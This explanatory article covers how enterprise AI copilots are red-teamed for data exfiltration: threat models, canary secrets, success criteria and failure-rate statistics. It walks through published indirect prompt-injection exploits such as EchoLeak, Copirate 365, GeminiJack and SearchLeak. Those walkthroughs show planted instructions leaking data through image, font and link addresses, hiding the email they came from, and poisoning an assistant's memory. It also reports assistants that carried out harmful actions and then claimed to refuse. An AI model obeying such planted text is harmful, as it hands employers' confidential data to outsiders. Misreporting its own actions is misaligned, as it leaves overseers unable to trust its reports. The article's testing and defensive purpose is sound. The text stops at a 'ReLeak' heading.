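# Testing enterprise AI copilots for data exfiltration: methods, findings and the reporting of results

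## What an enterprise copilot is and what counts as data exfiltration

An enterprise copilot is an AI assistant that answers an employee's requests using company data the employee is allowed to read. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, is a prominent example, and Google sells a comparable product called Gemini Enterprise. Such an assistant can summarise a week of email, find the current version of a contract or draft a reply to a customer. To do this, it needs access to a lot of internal material, much of it confidential. Companies and security researchers therefore test whether an outsider can exploit that access to make the assistant send company data out. This is called data exfiltration, and the authorised attempts to cause it are called red-team tests.

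### How a copilot answers a request

Every copilot relies on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The company's files are not part of the model, so the software around it has to fetch the relevant ones for each request. Microsoft's architecture guide for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes the process. The employee types a request, called a prompt. Copilot searches the company's emails, chats and documents through an interface called Microsoft Graph, a step known as grounding. It then sends the model the prompt and the material it found, and returns the response to the program the employee is using. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

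Suppose a manager at an engineering firm asks what the firm agreed with a supplier about delivery dates. The search might return two emails, a page of meeting notes and a draft contract. Excerpts from all four go into the model's input, along with the manager's question and the developer's standing instructions, and the model uses all of this to write its answer.

The search runs with the manager's permissions. Microsoft's security documentation describes the results as "security trimmed", meaning that they include only content the employee could already open. Other products leave more of this work to the customer. Google Cloud tells administrators to set up access control for a data source before they send its data to Gemini Enterprise. In a forum post titled *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, one customer reported that a test user could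 use the assistant to read a whole database table that the user could not open directly. The customer then found that the table needed an extra column of access settings. One forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a good reason for testers to check whether permissions carry over instead of assuming that they do.

Besides text, the response may include a link, or an image that the employee's browser fetches from a web address. Many copilots can also use connected tools, for example to send a message or write to another program. Each of these outputs can carry information out of the company.

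### Why retrieved text can work as an instruction

The model receives the question, the standing instructions and the retrieved excerpts as one run of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A sentence worded as a command in one of the supplier's emails may therefore affect the answer just as the manager's request does. Developers can mark the retrieved excerpts as untrusted and train models to give them less authority. Both measures make a model less likely to follow a planted command, but they do not rule it out.

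NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that the two look alike but calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests a similar cure. A programmer can pass the typed text to the database as a parameter, which the database engine will never treat as a command. A language model offers no such option because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that acts with someone's authority and that a stranger can induce to misuse it. On this view, prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. Microsoft (2025) takes a similar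 view, calling the risk inherent in how language models work, and tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read later, such as an email, and the user is the victim. Microsoft calls these user prompt injection attacks (UPIA) and cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the direct form to September 2022 and the indirect form to 2023, and notes that a single planted document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. Jailbreaking, which people often confuse with both, means getting a model to produce something its makers trained or told it to refuse. A jailbroken copilot might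 write an offensive joke without moving any company data.

The indirect form matters more for data theft. If permissions work, an employee who attacks their own copilot can already open the files it searches. An outsider has no account but can send the employee an email. According to Microsoft's security documentation, an attacker who succeeds this way can reach only what the victim can. That limits the exposure, but it can still be serious if the victim is a finance director with access to sensitive files.

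The copilot's search also has to retrieve the planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats this step as the bottleneck of the attack and criticises tests that show what happens after retrieval without showing that an ordinary question would have retrieved the text.

### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data through an assistant when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

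A copilot meets the first condition because its purpose is to read internal data. It meets the second if it reads email, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to that employee's mailbox. Outsiders can also put text in shared documents and web pages that the copilot reads.

The third condition varies most between products. Microsoft (2025) lists four ways data can leave. An image's web address can contain the stolen data, which the employee's browser sends to the attacker's server when it loads the image. A link can do the same, but only if the employee clicks it. A connected tool can write the data to a place the attacker can read. The last is a covert channel, in which an outsider learns one bit of information by observing whether the assistant used a certain tool.

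Vendors have mostly responded by closing exits. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft since April 2023, and observes that vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by closing an exit. According to Microsoft's security documentation, the company has removed exits that Copilot does not need and requires an employee's approval before Copilot sends an email. A copilot with every exit closed would meet only two of the conditions. An attacker could still plant text that distorts its answers, but could not use that text to get data out. But closing every exit is hard. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes EchoLeak, a flaw that the firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to this combination of outside text, access to confidential data and an open exit.

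### What counts as exfiltration

Data exfiltration is the movement of company data to a party outside the company who has no right to it. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) uses a broader definition from NIST's catalogue of security controls: the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Neither definition requires an attacker. The narrower one also specifies who receives the data, which determines whether most of the hard cases involving copilots count as exfiltration.

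Data that leaves a company with permission has not been exfiltrated. According to an older edition of Microsoft's privacy documentation, when Copilot needs information from the web, it sends a short search query to Bing, outside the protected service. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks for a report on a company that the firm may acquire, and Copilot sends out two queries, each made up of the target's name and one general word. An observer might learn something from these queries, but the customer permitted them by accepting terms that cover them, and its administrators can switch them off.

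Oversharing occurs when a copilot shows an employee internal data that loose permissions let them see but nobody intended them to. Microsoft calls it one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot, and elsewhere blames it on overlapping permissions and years of neglected housekeeping. The permissions still work as set, but an employee who would never have come across a badly filed salary list can now find it by asking a question. Oversharing is not exfiltration, because the data stays inside the company. It does make exfiltration worse, since an outsider who hijacks an employee's copilot can try to take whatever that copilot can find.

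Companies also attach confidentiality labels to files and set rules meant to stop a copilot from using the labelled files. If the copilot still summarises such a file for an employee who is allowed to read it, a control has failed, but no data has left the company.

Staff can also leak data with no copilot involved. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) reports that Samsung employees entered sensitive source code into ChatGPT, and that the company then banned such tools internally. Many security teams would call this exfiltration because the code went to an outside firm, but the employees moved it themselves, and fixing a company copilot would not have stopped them. A test of a copilot has to show that the copilot itself moved the data.

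Four invented cases at the engineering firm show how the definitions apply.

| Case | Who ends up with the data | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email contains hidden instructions. An engineer asks the copilot to summarise the day's mail, and the answer includes an image whose web address passes a contract price to the stranger's server. | The stranger | Exfiltration, by indirect prompt injection |
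| An intern asks about pay. The copilot answers from a spreadsheet that the personnel department left open to all staff. | The intern | Oversharing |
| A lawyer asks for a summary of her own drafts. The copilot includes one whose label should have kept it out. | The lawyer | Failed label, no exfiltration |
| A sales manager tells the copilot to send a client a progress update. The copilot adds the lowest price the firm would accept, which it found in internal meeting notes. | The client | Borderline |

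The last case fits the definition because the client is outside the company and has no right to the figure. But there was no attack, and the message went to the person the manager chose. It makes sense to count this as exfiltration, because the harm to the firm is the same as in a theft, but to report it separately, because the remedy is different. Filtering hostile emails would not have prevented this disclosure. Willison's conditions do not cover the case either, because they describe how an attacker steals data, and here there was no untrusted content.

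Such accidents are common in simulation. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 125 invented office tasks, each with four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see, such as a negotiator's walk-away price. When the recipient was outside the company, the models disclosed at least one sensitive item in between about 8% of tasks (GPT-4.1) and about 46% (Grok-3 and Qwen-2.5 32B). Messages to outsiders generally leaked less than messages between colleagues, which suggests that the models distinguished to some extent between the two. Models that passed on more of the needed information also tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (about 0.4). The study shows that sensitive data can reach outsiders without an attacker, but its figures do not give a rate for any copilot now on sale, because the data and office tools were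 simulated and newer models have since replaced those tested.

### What a red-team test is

A red-team test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail using an attacker's methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the practice mature in cybersecurity, where the team tries to break into a particular target, but much less clearly defined in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also uses the term for probing a model for harmful capabilities, which need not involve a break-in. NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly enough to cover both senses, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Exfiltration tests fit the older, narrower sense from cybersecurity, because the tester plays an outsider and tries to extract particular data. Microsoft reports that it runs such exercises on Copilot and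 that it hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot across its office products.

An audit compares settings and records with a requirement. An auditor at the engineering firm would list who can open the pay spreadsheet, and would find the intern's case without typing a prompt. But the auditor could not tell from the settings whether an attack through a stranger's email would succeed, because that depends partly on how the model responds to the planted text.

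A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and scores them by the same rule, which makes systems easy to compare. In *CI-Work*, each model faced the same 125 tasks, and another language model decided what each had disclosed, agreeing with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time. Using the same tasks also limits what a benchmark can find, because it covers only a finite number of the unlimited possible inputs, according to TDWI (2026), a training and research organisation for data professionals. A red team looks for inputs nobody has listed. Some benchmarks do contain attacks, but they don't adapt those attacks when a defence blocks them.

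A red team's freedom makes it useful, but it also makes the results depend on who took part and how long they tried. NIST cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. A team that fails to extract data from a copilot in a week has learned only that a week of its own effort was not enough.

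## How an exfiltration test is designed

A test team starts by writing a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and may try. *AI security testing*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends doing this before any test of an assistant that uses tools. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attack tools, specifies six things for every scenario: the application, its starting state, the security policy it must uphold, the violation the attacker wants to cause, the limits on the attacker's access, and the check that decides whether the violation happened. Teams that specify these differently can get very different results from the same copilot.

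### The attacker and the victim

The attacker may be an outsider who can email an employee, a colleague who can also edit internal documents and post in internal chats, or the copilot's own user. The user matters least because they already have access to the files. Microsoft ran a bounty programme for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 and warned researchers that prompt injections affecting only the attacker would typically earn no reward.

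In one scenario from Zhou and colleagues, the attacker, an ordinary member of a group chat, tries to make a company assistant post client information from an administrator's private conversation. If everyone in the group works for the company, a successful attack is a serious breach of confidentiality but not exfiltration. The same scenario would test for exfiltration if the group included a client or contractor.

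The threat model also limits what the attacker knows and controls. In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), the attacker controls the text of one web page, cannot change the assistant's standing instructions or call its tools, and does not know the secret. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), the attacker can plant text once and cannot intervene after the assistant starts work, but the red team gets a list of the tool calls that a successful attack would need. Zhu and Yang consider this reasonable because anyone who sets such a goal usually knows the steps. An outsider who has never seen a company's copilot might have to guess some of them.

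The team then decides what the victim does. In a zero-click attack, the victim only uses the copilot normally, while a one-click attack also requires the victim to open a link. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes a zero-click attack in which an outsider sends an email, the employee later asks Copilot for information, and the answer contains an image whose web address carries data out. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the company's red team exfiltrated data in several engagements with no human action after someone had started the assistant.

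The request also affects whether the copilot retrieves the planted text. Asking for a summary of the planted email by its subject line will almost always retrieve it, but an employee's question about next month's deliveries may not. OWASP advises testers to plant text in documents that realistic questions would bring up, including documents that rank low in the search, and to confirm retrieval before checking whether the model follows the instructions in the text. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) skipped this step in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* by pointing the assistant's web search straight at their own page. This isolated the model's behaviour but didn't measure how often an employee's search would lead to such a page.

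### The data and the exits

Most testers plant a canary, a unique fake secret that proves a leak if it turns up elsewhere. At the engineering firm, this could be an invented project code in a fake contract. Rahman and Kim chose a secret that unlocked nothing and had no use in the assistant's task, so its presence in an outgoing request could only be a leak. They acknowledge that a secret the assistant is allowed to send to one address but not another would make a harder and more realistic test.

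Canaries have other limits. A search for the exact code will miss a leak if the copilot paraphrases the contract or encodes the code before sending it. A leak of one short code also reveals little about whether an attacker could take a whole archive. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, addressed this second limit by adding tasks in which the attacker tries to make an assistant send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.

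Testing with real data would show what an attacker could find in a company's neglected folders, but each successful run could disclose that data. It is safer to copy the company's folder structure and permissions into a test installation and fill the folders with fake documents. This keeps the permission mistakes without exposing the real contents. The copy still won't reproduce everything, and Microsoft cautions that the synthetic data in its automated tester, the AI Red Teaming Agent, does not represent real-world data.

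The team must also list the routes for leaking data that it will monitor. Besides image addresses and links, these may include web requests, emails, files saved where an outsider can read them, and programs that the copilot runs. Rall and colleagues monitored web requests, and Zhou and colleagues checked outgoing email in one scenario. CAISI also tested whether an attacker could make the assistant download and run a program, which would allow a conventional attack on the user's computer. Testers who monitor only images will record a safe result even if the copilot saves a contract to a folder that a supplier can open. OWASP therefore asks testers to report what they did not test and to treat each gap as a finding.

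Rahman and Kim also count a run as a leak when the assistant reveals the secret in its reply to the user, because it was instructed not to. A count of exfiltration by a copilot should exclude such replies unless they also send the secret outside, for example in an image URL.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and the attack budget

A fixed test uses a prepared set of attacks. Rall and colleagues tested every model with 1,068 attacks, using 12 versions of each of 89 templates, including the original. A fixed set works well for comparing models, and a company can also rerun it after each update. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents a tool that lets developers turn a red team's findings into permanent tests that run whenever they change the product.

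In an adaptive test, the attackers revise their attacks in response to the defences they meet. CAISI worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks against one Claude model. They developed the attacks on some simulated office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so the result did not depend on tuning an attack to one task. The strongest new attack had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

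Competitions bring in many more human attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and found at least one successful attack on each. Few companies could organise anything similar for their own copilot, so many will use automated tools. Zhou and colleagues tested four of these against 46 scenarios. Each had a verified success rate of 21% to 25%, and together they succeeded in only 18 scenarios. If one such tool finds no successful attack, that is therefore weak evidence that a copilot is safe.

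Adaptive attackers also need feedback. Zhu and Yang's tool scores a failed attack by how far the assistant got through the steps the attacker wanted, then uses that score to improve the next attempt. An outsider attacking a live copilot usually sees only whether any data arrived. A red team that can read the assistant's internal records will find more flaws in the same time, but its success rate will overstate what an outsider could achieve.

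The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the time, that the attacker gets for each goal. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A sensible budget depends on the attacker in the threat model. A criminal can easily send another email, although each one gives the company another chance to notice the attack. If the attacker needs to get a document into a shared folder, one or two attempts may be more realistic.

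### What counts as success

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Judges use criteria that differ greatly in strictness, and this table lists them from weakest to strictest.

| Success criterion | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model states an intention to send the data | The text of its reply | The model may not do what it announces |
| The secret appears in an output | A reply, link or tool request containing the canary | A later control may still stop the data |
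| An outside server logs the secret | A record on a server the tester controls | The log does not show whether the company noticed |
| The secret arrives and no alert fires | The server log and the company's alert records | The result depends on the company's monitoring and on how long the tester waits |

A model's own account of what it did is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues point out that an assistant saying it has disclosed private information does not prove that it did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that assistants built with two common toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, so a judge who read only the refusal would have recorded the run as safe.

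Looking for the secret in an output avoids this problem. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent uses pattern matching to find data formatted like, for example, a financial or medical record. Rahman and Kim gave the model mock tools that recorded each request without opening a connection. Their method is safe and easy to repeat. It shows that the model tried to send the secret, but not whether a real product would have blocked the request.

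A log on an outside server is much stronger evidence, because the data recorded there has passed every control on its way out. Rall and colleagues gave each attack a separate address on their server, so the log also showed which attack had worked. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses a canary in the opposite direction. The tester puts a token on a server, tries to make the assistant fetch it, and confirms the flaw only if the token appears in the assistant's reply. A token in the reply proves that the assistant can contact an address the attacker chooses, but a further test is needed to show that company data can leave by the same route.

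The strictest criterion also requires that no alert fires. OWASP allows a system to pass even when an attack succeeds, if an alert and a quick response would reduce the harm to an acceptable level. That is reasonable for a theft that takes hours, because security staff could interrupt it. It is much harder to justify when a single image request sends the data out, because the data has gone before anyone reads the alert. Testers should therefore record whether the data arrived and whether an alert fired as separate results.

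If the planted email never reaches the mailbox or the copilot times out, the run counts as neither a success nor a failure of the attack, because the tester has learned nothing about the copilot's resistance. Zhou and colleagues separate such runs from those in which the attack reached the copilot and failed.

### How many times to repeat a test

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. Rahman and Kim ran one configuration of GPT-4o twice, with 160 trials each time, and counted 64 leaks in the first set and 51 in the second (40% and 32%). Each trial paired a clean web page with a poisoned one, and they counted a success only when the model leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page but not after reading the clean one. Without that comparison, a tester could attribute a leak to the attack when it would have happened anyway.

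A small number of repeats can make a system look safer than it is. If a copilot leaks nothing in 20 independent runs, its true leak rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. OWASP asks testers to report rates rather than a single pass or fail, and warns them not to dismiss a rare outcome that would do great harm. Microsoft's RAMPART instead lets developers set a pass mark, such as safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. That mark may suit a minor fault in a product under development, but in a test for data theft it would pass a copilot that sent out a contract in one run out of five.

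### One test, three headlines

Suppose testers at the engineering firm send a planted email to a test mailbox and run a routine request 200 times, restoring the mailbox after each run. They record how far the attack gets.

| Stage | Runs | Share of all 200 runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot retrieves the email | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| The copilot follows its instruction | 36 | 18% | 30% |
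| The copilot puts sensitive data in an outgoing request | 18 | 9% | 50% |
| The outside server receives the data | 6 | 3% | 33% |

One tester reports a failure rate of 3%, because data reached the server in 6 of 200 runs. Another reports 30%, because the copilot obeyed in 36 of the 120 runs in which it had read the email. A third reports "vulnerable: yes", because at least one attack worked. All three results are correct, but they describe different things. The 3% estimates how often this email and request together lead to theft. The 30% measures how often the copilot obeys a planted instruction once it has read it. The "yes" shows that theft is possible, and would be the same if data had arrived in all 200 runs.

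The 3% figure is the best of the three for estimating the firm's exposure to this attack, but it is imprecise. With 6 successes in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The figure also depends on the request the testers chose. If the request had always retrieved the email and the later stages had succeeded at the same rates, the figure would have been 5% (6 of 120).

The full table is more useful to the firm than any single figure because each drop points to a different control. The search left out the email in 80 runs. The model did not follow the instruction in 84 of the remaining 120. Of the 18 outgoing requests, 12 never arrived, and the testers need to find out why. If a filter blocked them, a control worked. If the testers' own server was down, the 3% is too low and they should repeat those runs.

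Suppose the firm's monitoring raised an alert in four of the six successful runs. The strictest criterion would then give 2 of 200, or 1%. This is the rate of unnoticed theft, and calling it the exfiltration rate would be misleading because the outsider received the data in all six runs.

### A bare model, a simulated office or a live tenant

The last major choice is where to run the test. A tenant is a customer's installation of a cloud product, with its own accounts, data and settings.

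| Setting | What the tester attacks | What it leaves out | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A model with a prompt and perhaps a few mock tools | The product's search, permissions, filters and display | Access to the model |
| Simulated office | An assistant connected to copies of mail, chat and file systems | The vendor's private controls, the company's real permissions and its security staff | A test environment and access to the model |
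| Live tenant | The product as customers use it | A view of the vendor's internal systems and control over updates | The tenant owner's permission and compliance with the vendor's rules |

Testers can easily run thousands of trials on a bare model, but the results may not carry over to a product. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, some attacks made GPT-4o leak data in every trial through OpenAI's API, but none of the 48 valid trials in the ChatGPT product produced a leak. Rahman and Kim could not see inside the product, so they do not claim to know why. Forty-eight trials are also too few to rule out a leak rate of several per cent. Even so, reporting the model's leak rate as the product's would clearly be wrong.

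A model tested on its own can also look safer than the product built on it. Microsoft's red team warns that such tests will not reveal attacks that get around human approval or build up over several steps. OWASP therefore recommends testing with the same model version, permissions and settings as the live product, keeping the filters on, and sending attacks by the route real data would take.

A simulated office can include many of these steps without putting real data at risk. Chen and colleagues built more than 50 environments that imitate services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, with judges that inspect the state of the simulated systems after an attack. Testers can reset each environment to the same starting point so that messages and saved memories from one run don't affect the next. Zhou and colleagues instead used existing open-source applications and replaced outside services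 where necessary, for example with a Gmail emulator.

Simulations can contain faults. CAISI staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, a widely used test framework from ETH Zurich, and fixed various bugs in its attack scenarios. Zhu and Yang note that an assistant may have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to complete the attacker's task. For example, a copilot that cannot reliably send an email will be hard to exploit by email. Testers should therefore also measure how well the assistant does ordinary work.

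Only a test on a live tenant shows how the vendor's actual controls behave. In rules of engagement that cover its productivity tools and AI services, Microsoft encourages customers and researchers to create trial tenants, try to break through an AI system's restrictions and test their own monitoring. A trial tenant with invented staff and mail is often the best compromise because it combines the real product with harmless data. However, it does not show what years of careless file-sharing have exposed in the company's own tenant.

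Testers need permission because unauthorised access to computers is a crime in many countries, including the United States and Britain. A customer can authorise a test of its own tenant, but not access to another customer's data. Microsoft forbids such access without explicit permission, and a tester who comes across someone else's data by accident must stop, notify Microsoft and delete the data. Microsoft also bans using its services to phish other people, so sending planted emails to test mailboxes is safer than sending them to unsuspecting staff. It offers a legal safe harbour for testing in good faith, but testers who break the rules may lose their accounts or face legal action.

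Older guidance on permission can mislead testers. Microsoft has not required pre-approval for security tests of Azure, its cloud computing platform, since June 2017, but it says this process does not apply to its other cloud services. A tester of Microsoft 365 Copilot should rely on the current rules of engagement and the product's terms. Microsoft's terms for the Copilot programming interfaces contain a waiver that applies to direct competitors who use the interfaces for benchmarking.

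These rules make it harder to measure failure rates. Microsoft bans automated tests that generate excessive traffic and reserves the right to interrupt any attack, even one that is part of a valid test. An attack may therefore fail because Microsoft stopped the tester rather than because Copilot blocked it. Testers must also report a flaw immediately and may not exploit it beyond an initial proof of concept. On a strict reading, a researcher who finds a new way to extract data may show that it works but may not run it another 199 times to measure how often it works.

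## Data leaks demonstrated in live products

Most public knowledge of data theft from copilots comes from demonstrations, which show that a leak is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Typically, a security researcher sets up a test account in the real product, plants an instruction in an email or document, uses the copilot as an employee would, and shows that a secret has reached an outside server. Microsoft bans researchers from exploiting a flaw beyond an initial proof of concept, which gives them a reason to stop at a demonstration.

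A single successful leak disproves a claim that data cannot leave by that route, but only for the version tested, and the vendor can change the product overnight. Researchers also often extract only a sample of the data. A researcher who extracts the subject line of an email may infer that the same attack could have taken a salary file, since the copilot could read both. That may well be right, but the researcher has demonstrated only the theft of the subject line.

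### EchoLeak

Later researchers use EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a point of comparison. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it in January 2025. An attacker sent an employee one email, from any address, and the employee did not need to open it. According to the finders' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the theft took place when the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

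The attack had to get past four controls. Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections, but the email read like a business request to its human recipient and the classifier let it through. Copilot also removes outside links from its answers, but this filter missed some less common ways of writing a link. Those two failures already gave Aim Labs a one-click attack. Copilot would show a link with confidential data in its address, and the data would leak if the employee clicked it.

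To remove the need for a click, the researchers replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material for a page, did not include the attacker's server. The researchers therefore looked for a service on the list that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Microsoft Teams that did not require this step. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the data in the address.

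The last control was Copilot's list of sources, which might have drawn the employee's attention to a strange email. The email contained an instruction not to cite it, and Copilot complied. The case study *EchoLeak* adds that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Ravia states that the attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and details such as the user's name. This is less than everything the employee could read. At the engineering firm, a question about holiday rules might have fetched nothing worth stealing, while a question about a bid would have let the attacker take the firm's prices.

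Aim Labs also dealt with retrieval, a step that many tests skip. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search engine worked. A short email on one subject will match only a few questions, so they wrote a long one that touched on many workplace topics. Copilot then retrieved it in response to questions on various subjects, which shows that the attack did not depend on one exact question. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, and the result does not show how many employees would have triggered the attack in an average week.

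Microsoft began partial fixes in April 2025 and completed the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June under the public identifier CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack before the repair.

The case study overstates how new EchoLeak was when it calls it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a live AI system. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, a comment on the finders' article, Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's own claim is narrower and easier to defend: earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or severely limited what the attacker could take, and EchoLeak did neither. The term "real-world" in the case study's title fits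 the product but could mislead readers about the attack, because the only known attackers were the researchers.

### Fonts, images and late approval

In October 2025, five months after the EchoLeak fix, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported another way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an article on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that starts with a shared Word document. The victim opens the document and sends Copilot a message, in this case just a greeting. Text planted in the document makes Copilot find a particular email and display a preview of a small web page. The page requests a font from the attacker's server, using an address that contains the text of the email.

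Copilot blocked ordinary images in such previews, and its content security policy restricted where other images could come from. The rules for fonts were looser and let the request go straight to Rehberger's server. At first the victim had to switch to the preview by hand, but Rehberger found that the planted text could make Copilot open it. He demonstrated the theft in the desktop and online versions of Word and in Excel. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-24299) on 5 March 2026. The attack counts as zero-click, though it requires more of the victim than an attack through an unread email, because the victim has to be working in a stranger's document.

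Rehberger's planted text made Copilot search the mailbox, so, unlike in EchoLeak, the data at risk did not depend on what the victim asked about. In a further test, he made Copilot save an instruction in its long-term memory, which carries over between conversations. Copilot then leaked passwords and codes that the user typed in later chats. Microsoft reported a fix for this in December 2025. Testers who wipe the assistant's memory after every run would need a separate test to find this kind of leak.

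*GeminiJack* (2025), by the security firm Noma Security, describes a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that allowed a zero-click attack. An outsider planted instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant collected data from connected sources such as Gmail and Google Docs and placed it in an image address, which the browser then loaded. Google changed how the product works with its retrieval system.

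In January 2026, PromptArmor, another security firm, reported a leak from Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking and planning program Notion. A user asked the assistant to update a page using an outside document, and hidden text in the document made the assistant add an image whose address contained the page's contents. Notion asked the user to approve the edit, but the browser had already loaded the image, so rejecting the edit did not prevent the leak. PromptArmor said the flaw was unpatched at publication.

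### Varonis's one-click attacks

The data security company Varonis published three attacks on Microsoft assistants in 2026, all of which start with the victim clicking a link. Only one, SearchLeak, targeted an enterprise copilot.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack through the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. A link to this function can include a search phrase, which Copilot treated as an instruction as well as a search. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters had no basis for blocking it. When the victim clicked it, Copilot searched their mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the stolen text.

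Two controls then failed. Copilot converts risky page code in an answer into harmless text, but it did so only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The content security policy should still have blocked a request to an unknown server, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's Bing search engine. One of Bing's image services would fetch any address it received, and so passed the data to the attacker.

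The attack that Varonis describes step by step steals one email's title, which contains a security code. Varonis also lists calendar entries, salary information and acquisition plans as data at risk. The list is plausible because Copilot could search all of these for the victim, but Varonis did not demonstrate their theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*.

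The other two attacks targeted Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. In Reprompt, one click on a genuine Microsoft link started the attack. The attacker's server then sent further commands, through which the attacker could ask, for example, which files the user had opened that day or where the user lived. Varonis explains, in a text republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that inspecting the link would not have revealed what the attacker wanted. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates the fix to January 2026.

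The news site CyberMaterial reports that, according to Varonis, the Reprompt attack did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) says the attack "bypasses enterprise security controls entirely", which readers could mistake for a finding about the enterprise product.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) places the CoSnitch flaw (CVE-2026-24301) in Copilot Personal but refers to data leaving "enterprises". Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* concludes that the attack appears limited to the personal version, and a piece from the United Nations University also treats it as a consumer flaw.

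The CoSnitch attack began with a link that ran the attacker's prompt when the victim clicked it. By itself, this exposed only what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected other services, the attacker could also reach Gmail messages, Drive files and calendar entries, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Another part of the attack used a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's memory, where they remained even after a password change. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026.

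An employee who connects a work account to a personal assistant puts company data at risk, but the company's problem is then unapproved software, much like Samsung's with ChatGPT. Reprompt and CoSnitch should therefore stay out of any count of enterprise copilot leaks, though they are still useful leads for testers. Varonis, for example, first found the link technique in Copilot Personal and was surprised that it also worked in Enterprise Search, where it expected stronger protection.

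### ReLeak

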